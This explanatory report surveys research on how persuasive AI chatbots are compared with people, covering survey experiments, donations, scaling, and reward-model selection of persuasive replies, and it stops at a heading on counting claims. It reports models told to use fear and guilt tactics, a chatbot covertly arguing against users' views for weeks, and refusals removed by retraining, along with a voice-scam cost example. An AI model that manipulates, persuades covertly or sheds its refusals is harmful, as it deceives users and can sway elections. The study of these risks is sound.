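# Forecasting AI persuasion, deception and impersonation, and what they mean for fraud and elections

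## What is being forecast, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It mostly involves chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It also increasingly involves programs that generate voices, pictures and video. These tools have obvious uses for advertisers, charities and political campaigns, but also for swindlers and governments that want to meddle in other countries' elections. Political scientists, psychologists and AI developers have been measuring how persuasive these systems are and trying to forecast how much more persuasive they will become.

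In a much-quoted early forecast, posted on X in October 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman expected AI to "be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

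The 2023 forecast has no date and no measure for deciding whether it has come true. "Superhuman" could mean better than an average person or better than the best advocate, and "persuasion" could mean winning one argument or swinging an election. If the forecast is about text conversations between strangers, its first half has come true, based on the results of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Testing it for votes and money requires a different kind of evidence.

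### Four overlapping words

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. A woman who convinces her brother to get a flu vaccination by showing him hospital figures has persuaded him. Some writers use the word only for appeals to reason, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field. The broad definition suits the experiments better, because a person or chatbot told to change someone's mind will usually mix good arguments with unfair tactics.

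Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding its purpose. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Citing the benefits is rational persuasion and shaming the client is manipulation, though the coach can do both in the same sentence. The shaming can work without the client believing anything false.

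Deception requires a false belief that serves the deceiver's goal. For example, a man might say his car has had one owner when it has had four, in order to sell it. He could also deceive with a true statement, by saying he has never had an accident in a car that he bought last week. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes that most definitions also require the deceiver to intend the false belief. That condition is hard to apply to a language model, since it is unclear what would count as the model's beliefs or intentions. Some researchers therefore look at behaviour, and ask whether a system regularly produces false beliefs in people while pursuing some goal other than the truth.

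Impersonation is passing as a particular person, or as a human being, by text, voice, image or video. A caller who tells a grandmother "it's me, I've lost my phone" is impersonating her grandson, and the fraud depends on her believing him. In political argument, impersonation may matter little. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The chatbot introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, and the difference in effect was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03.

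### Ability and willingness

A model's ability is what it can do when told to do its best. Its willingness is how often it engages in a behavior, whether or not it is asked to, and the term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. Tests often fail to separate the two. For example, a model that refuses to write propaganda scores zero on a propaganda test, even if it could have written it well.

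*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics separately from how often it changed people's minds. The study included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. The number of people who changed their minds on policy did not differ significantly between these two conditions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

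*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) measured only willingness, by counting how often models tried to persuade a simulated listener on harmful topics. A high count is a reason to worry about a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the attempts would have convinced anyone. Ability also doesn't predict willingness well. In *DecepEval* (2026), a set of deception tests, some models of similar coding ability deceived at quite different rates.

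### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the figures in this field come from one study design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it with 76,977 people in Britain, and the 2026 study follows it closely.

Researchers recruit paid adult participants online. Each participant rates three statements about a policy from 0 to 100, and the average of the three ratings is that person's opinion. Software then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a fixed position or to join a control group that has no persuasive conversation. In the 2026 study, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. Conversations run from two to ten turns, and the persuasive ones in 2026 had a median length of 14 minutes. Everyone then rates the same statements again. The persuasive effect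 is the average opinion afterwards among people who talked with the persuasive chatbot, minus the average in the control group.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in politics, mood and stubbornness. The control group shows how much answers change for other reasons, including being asked twice. The first rating lets researchers correct for chance differences between the groups and identify the people who started as opponents. The results can still be biased if people who dislike being argued with quit before the second rating. In the 2026 study, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out at that stage, and in two of the four experiments the dropout was uneven across conditions. The researchers therefore checked that their main comparisons held under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

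Some experiments replace the conversation with a static message, a single persuasive text that the reader cannot reply to. Many experiments also record claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in one conversation.

### Points, standard deviations and votes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment produces these average opinions:

| Group | Before | After |
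|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuasive chatbot | 50 | 62 |
| Talked about something neutral | 50 | 52 |

The chatbot's group moved by 12 percentage points, but the control group moved by 2 without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions spread. A 10-point effect is 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, but 0.25 if people disagree more and the standard deviation is 40.

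The effect on a yes/no count is more erratic because it depends heavily on how many people start near the cutoff. Suppose ten people all score 45, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. A 10-point shift moves all ten to 55, and the number of supporters goes from zero to ten. If they had all started at 20, the same shift would have moved them to 30 and added no supporters.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one experiment in all three ways. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

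| | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Yes/no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |

The effect of the same conversation can be reported as "about a third of a standard deviation", which sounds modest, or as "21 points", which sounds like a landslide. The last column needs some care because it uses one of the three survey questions and counts neutral answers as votes against, so a person who moves from neutral to mild support is counted as a vote won. The 1-point figure is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

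Conversion rates and relative percentages can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that 48% of people who began as opponents ended up on the AI's side, while the average effect across all participants was about 14 points. The 48% covers only opponents and includes any who would have switched anyway. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with the model GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message, but that relative increase was a difference of 2.94 percentage points.

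The choice of unit even affects persistence, the share of an immediate effect that remains weeks or months later. On the three-question scale that Chen and colleagues used, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points in five weeks, so 57% of it persisted. When support for the tuition policy alone was measured with a yes/no question, it initially rose by about 13 percentage points and was still up by about 5 a month later, so under 40% of the effect persisted.

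### How developers train a model, and who can run it

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the initial training, computers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, well across trillions of tokens. Effective compute is an estimate of the arithmetic involved and the usual measure of a model's scale. A common rule is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A log scaling law is a relation in which each tenfold increase in scale adds the same amount of ability. For example, if ten times the compute added two points of persuasive effect, a hundred times would add four.

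Post-training then shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and how forcefully it argues. Developers may train it further on example conversations, or use a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

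The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and change it. The smaller Llama models, for example, fit on a laptop. A closed model such as GPT-4.5 stays on its developer's servers, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts. A developer can't do this with a copy on someone else's machine, and the copy's owner can retrain it to stop refusing. The refusals trained into an open-weight model are therefore a weak safeguard against a determined user.

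### From ability to harm

Between a capable system and an emptied bank account or a changed election result there are several links. The system has the ability. Running it has a cost. People with bad intentions must get access to it. They must then achieve exposure, meaning that some share of the population meets the system at all. Some fraction of those contacts succeeds, and each success moves a certain amount of money or number of votes. Roughly,

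harm = people contacted × share who engage × success per contact × loss (or votes) per success

Cost and access limit the first term, and ability mainly affects the third. Because the terms are multiplied together, forecasting one of them is not enough to forecast the final outcome.

In another example with invented numbers, a gang has $10,000 to spend on scam phone calls, and each call costs $1. One person in five answers, one in 200 of those pays, and each victim loses $1,500. The gang therefore makes 10,000 calls and takes $15,000 from 10 victims. A voice clone that is twice as convincing doubles the takings to $30,000. A clone that is no more convincing but cuts the cost of a call to ten cents raises them to $150,000, provided that the gang can find enough numbers and people keep answering. Tracking only how convincing the voices are would miss the larger change.

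Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining a vote through chatbot conversations. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and they point out that most AI studies measure only acceptance. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If each one has the lasting 5-point effect found in their survey, twenty conversations yield one vote, for about $74.

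Getting many people to talk to the chatbot was harder. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and some 57,000 votes. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double the votes, while getting one viewer in ten to start talking would multiply them by eleven. These estimates assume that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey-takers, which Chen and colleagues doubt. Tappin (2025) argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than the typical item, whereas the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

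Low exposure explains only part of why the covertly persuasive chatbot had so little effect. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, 60% of the people who used it had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. If exposure had been the only difference, the covert effect should have been about 60% of that, or 0.22, but it was 0.034. Even if that effect came entirely from the people who were exposed, it would be about 0.06 for each of them, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills was much less persuasive than a conversation about basic income.

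## How persuasive have AI systems become, compared with people?

In typed conversations between strangers, the best AI systems of 2026 change opinions nearly twice as much as professional canvassers do. In early 2025, most experiments still found AI and people about equally persuasive. Better models explain some of the difference, but researchers also changed how they run the tests, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

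### Rough parity until early 2025

Even before chatbots became fluent, AI agents were, overall, as persuasive as people. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, found this by combining 121 randomised experiments on agents such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors.

Early large language models were about as persuasive as people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that short messages written by OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 about policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons shifted readers' opinions about as much as messages written by ordinary people. In April 2024 Anthropic used the same method to test three generations of its Claude models. Each generation was more persuasive than the last, and arguments by the newest, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ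 statistically from human-written ones in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues later pointed out that the comparison with human-written arguments was weakened because the people who read those arguments were much more likely to have taken part before.

The first hint that AI might be more persuasive than people came from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debate pairs where the two sides were not equally persuasive.

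*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled direct comparisons of AI and human persuasion published up to May 2025. Only seven studies met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied a lot around that average, and about three quarters of the variation was more than chance would produce. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used static messages.

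When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies to their average in date order, the early ones tended to find humans more persuasive, and the later ones brought the average difference between AI and humans to zero. They warn against reading this as progress in the models, because the later studies also used more conversations and more personalisation. Their attempt to separate these influences implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, but it fitted six coefficients to 12 data points, which are too few to support that conclusion.

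Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of human opponent. Two teams tested the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got different results. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, it was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for tuition benefits for undocumented immigrants. Claude moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349. But Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that Claude was more persuasive than paid human persuaders.

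In the experiment, people answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, while a chat partner, either Claude or a human, argued for an answer. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. People gave the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. Someone who ignored their partner would give that answer about half the time, so Claude raised the rate by roughly 17 percentage points and humans by about 10. The gap was widest for wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. Claude's influence, unlike the humans', faded over the ten questions.

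These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose the teacher's video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research, so it is harder to outperform than an online worker improvising about trivia.

### Newer models against campaign videos

The same Yale group repeated its comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people and two issues, immigration and the minimum wage. In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants chatted with an AI about tuition benefits for undocumented immigrants and others watched a human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds. On a yes/no measure of support, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5.

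The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead used a human result from their 2025 study, reweighted to match the new participants. Reweighting lowered the figure for the human advertisement from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models from three of the four developers. The table gives each model's effect in percentage points.

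| Developer | August 2025 | Immigration | Minimum wage | November 2025 | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Claude came first on both issues in both experiments. Grok came last every time except on the minimum wage in August, when it scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1. But the order depends on the instructions. In November, when the researchers told the models to rely on information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20.3 and GPT-5 scored 11.0. When they simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5 scored 20.4 and Claude 17.4.

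AI chatbots changed people's views less in November than in August, but the test had also changed. In August every chatbot argued for a fixed position, while in November it argued against whatever the participant already believed. Grok 4's effect on immigration views fell from 18.8 to 12.0 points even though it was nominally the same model both times, so it can serve as a rough baseline for the others. Claude's lead over Grok on the minimum wage grew from 3.2 points in August to 6.0 in November. This might mean that the newer Claude is more persuasive, but the 2.8-point increase is well within its margin of error of about 5 points. The November experiment had no human persuaders because the researchers thought the older models had already outperformed people.

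The best evidence of improvement is the tuition question, which the group asked in both years. In the 2025 study, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 points. In August 2025, a shorter video had almost the same effect, while the AI effect had risen to 20 points. Even in this comparison, the instructions changed along with the models. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues had told Claude to write at an eighth-grade reading level, listen and build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers do, and it wrote a median of 258 words per conversation. The newer models had no such instructions and wrote 614.

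### Debaters and canvassers

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with people in the same chat window. This is a harder test than comparing AI with a video, which cannot respond to the viewer. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, which covered ten British policy questions, the AI moved opinions more than every group of humans did.

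| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | Recruited online without selection | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who held about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

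The humans had good reasons to try hard. The expert persuaders could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The 19 canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week ahead. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points relative to the control group, so the AI's effect in the same comparison was about 12.8 points. No individual human persuader outperformed the AI.

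In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. This suggests that the humans didn't lose just because they tried to compete with the AI on facts.

The researchers then gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool. According to Clark in *Import AI 462* (2026), the tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see both how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points without coaching and 4.1 with it. Some of that improvement may reflect which debaters chose to come back. The coached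 debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which also reduced the number of claims it made.

### Real donations

Changing a survey answer takes little effort, so a persuader who is good at changing survey answers may be bad at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested effects on both attitudes and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Results on opinions therefore can't be used as a substitute for results on actions such as donating.

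In their fourth experiment with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations directly. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser, talked with Claude Opus 4.6, or were in the control group. Each then chose how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

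Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so Claude was a little over three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. These figures come from the November revision. Early accounts of the experiment give smaller numbers, such as Clark's summary of the June version, which reports a gap of 10.8 points and a ratio of nearly three.

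The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. However, the sums were tiny, and donors were giving away money the researchers had just given them. The results might be quite different if people were asked for £20 a month of their own money.

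### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions disappears within months. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the effect of the teacher's video faded about as fast as the chatbot's, with 56% and 57% respectively remaining on the five-point scale after five weeks.

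The longest follow-up comes from the expert experiments. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

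About 14% of the AI's effect remained later, compared with 5% of the humans'. Given the margin of error on the later figures, the share remaining could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for the AI and from 0% to 26% for the humans. The researchers had some reason to expect AI arguments to wear off faster, since long, rapid messages give people less opportunity to question them. They did not observe this, but the figures are too rough to rule it out or to show that AI arguments last longer.

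The fading also seems to slow down. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. The surviving 1.9 points fit better with a fast early drop followed by a small lasting effect, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and topics. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the lasting effect also suggests people were not merely giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

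About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants in the charity experiment another £1 to divide. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but the experiments did not test this.

### Why these results do not form a trend line

It is tempting to put the studies in order and draw a line through them.

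| Study | AI | Human persuader | Measure | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three-minute video | Points on a five-point scale | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid participants, live | Share of quiz answers won | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Four models from 2025 | Short video | Percentage points of yes/no support | 20.3 | 13.5 |
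| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Several frontier models | Canvassers, live | Points on a 0–100 scale | 12.8 | 6.9 |

The researchers in the last two rows used different scales, so the figures don't show that AI lost a third of its persuasive power within a year. Converting everything to standard deviations would fix the units but not the other differences. The topics range from trivia to immigration, and people's views on some are easier to shift than on others. The direction of persuasion also matters. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of a policy 26.2 points towards it, but moved supporters only 11.8 points away. Chen and colleagues used a control group that watched an unrelated video, while the control group in the expert study had a neutral chat with an AI.

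The test format has also changed, which would create an upward trend even if the models had not improved. Early studies mostly used static messages, while recent ones use conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

A proper time series would require repeating the same test about every six months. Researchers would keep the questions, recruitment, control conversation and time limit fixed, and have the models argue both sides of every issue. They would try several sets of instructions on each model and report the best result, since a single prompt can reverse the ranking of Claude and GPT-5. They would also record each model's exact version, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

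Two comparisons would be particularly useful in every round. One is with an old open-weight model. Its parameters never change, so if its effect drops, the audience or the political mood must have changed, whether or not the newer models have too. The other is with a new group of human persuaders each time, given the same pay and preparation. Without the human group, the test could show that AI is improving but not whether its lead over people is growing. The test should include a donation or a petition alongside the opinion ratings, and a follow-up after a set number of months.

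Such a test would be expensive. If opinions vary by 20 points after allowing for people's first ratings, researchers would need about 1,600 people per model to detect a 2-point difference between two models with 80% reliability. They would need more than 6,000 per model to detect a 1-point difference. Chen and colleagues call for continuous benchmarking of this kind.

### Text, pay and strangers

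AI systems' recent wins over live human persuaders all came in typed chat. That format favors a system that can produce about 300 words in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to reply. The expert study's rules added to the imbalance by barring persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. People may do better face to face, where they can use their voice, status and visible sympathy, but the evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening on a video call did not increase persuasion.

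The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to talk and were earning about £12 an hour. The AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers checked, but none of those subgroups includes people who would leave the chat rather than talk. Velez and colleagues found little effect when a chatbot argued covertly during everyday use. Akbulut and colleagues point out that most earlier work is about public policy and uses British and American samples.

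Finally, the human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the experiments did not compare AI with people the listeners already trusted, such as a family doctor, an old friend or a colleague. The experiments also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who might be more persuasive than the debaters and charity canvassers who took part.

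## What makes an AI system more persuasive?

Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but post-training and instructions can matter more than size. AI's advantage over human debaters and canvassers seems to depend heavily on how many factual claims it makes in a conversation. Giving the model personal information about the listener has helped surprisingly little.

### Model size and single messages

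The first large study of how model size affects persuasion used static messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, including affirmative action and healthcare for veterans. Everyone outside the control group read a message of about 150 to 250 words, and then all 25,982 participants, who were American adults, gave their opinion on one of the issues. The researchers gave all the open-weight models the same post-training, so that differences in post-training would not be mistaken for effects of size.

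The results fit a log scaling law. A model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinions by 5.77 points, and the effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds 2.9, so each further point requires a bigger increase in size than the last.

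Larger models seemed to do better mainly because small ones often failed at the basic task. The researchers gave each model a score out of 3 for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less had no persuasive effect, and between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

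If larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task better, the benefit of size should run out, because the best models of 2024 already had perfect task-completion scores. A log law on its own never levels off. The formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, would be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion. But neither of those two models was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers had not planned the analysis of task scores in advance. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), more cautiously calls task completion a "potential mediator".

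### Model size in conversation

In 2025, the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested how model size affects persuasion in conversations, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in effective compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). This is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 2.9 points for static messages, which is for a tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute, which would add 3.2 points at the 2025 rate.

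The effect of size was clearest among open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically, where a tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The last of the three *Levers* studies compared four of these company-trained models.

| Model | Estimated compute (operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
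|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 |

Grok 3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the newer of two GPT-4o versions. The only difference between those versions was their post-training, yet their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. That is more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not tell which part of the post-training was responsible.

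The format matters about as much. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it added another 3.6.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples to imitate. They chose about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's opinions more than their starting opinions, demographics and assigned issue would predict. Training on these conversations increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

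Their second method, using a reward model to pick the best of at least 12 draft replies, worked better. To train the reward model, the researchers cut earlier conversations off after the first turn, after the second, and so on. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read these partial conversations and predict how far the person's opinion would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and the person's ratings of the conversation, which was meant to make it less likely to learn chance patterns in the data.

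The chatbot's parameters stay the same, so all the improvement comes from selection. The improvement is larger when the drafts differ more in persuasiveness and the reward model ranks them more accurately. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the ranking is perfect, the best of 12 drafts will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Writing more drafts therefore soon brings little extra benefit.

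Selecting among candidate replies added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-weight Llama models. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference.

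Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. That is plausible, but their small model relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service on data from tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion. Someone with a laptop and a copy of Llama would have to find substitutes for the reward model and its training data. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts with persuasion scores to train persuasive models. However, the method might work better than it did in 2025, when the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instructions.

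An experiment published in October 2026 seems to contradict the finding on fine-tuning. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested its static texts on 835 Americans. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then used supervised fine-tuning on claims paired with arguments for them. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trained the model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that persuaded people more.

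Supervised fine-tuning raised opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone, while preference optimisation had no measurable further effect. But a model trained on conspiracy blogs may be bad at arguing for an assigned claim, so the fine-tuning may only have taught it to do the task. That would fit the 2024 findings on task completion. The Llama models in the *Levers* experiments could already hold a conversation before their persuasion training, so they had less to gain from it.

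The result for preference optimisation is also weak evidence against the method, because the pairs came from the same dataset as the previous stage. The study was not preregistered, and its GPT-4 texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text, even though the researchers had asked for persuasive texts and tailored them to each reader. This differs from most other experiments, so it is risky to generalise from this one.

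### Personal information

Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. The fear grew after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted individual voters in 2016. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations. The simplest was to show the chatbot the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The other two used this information and details such as age, education and party to train either the chatbot or the reward model.

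In the *Levers* experiments, which tested almost 77,000 people, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Salvi and colleagues had earlier found a much larger advantage for GPT-4 when it had personal details about its debate opponent, but in a smaller study of 900 people.

Even the chatbots without personal information could read what people typed and answer their objections. The experiments measured only how much personal information added to this, so responding to the individual may still be useful despite the small effect.

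### Counting claims

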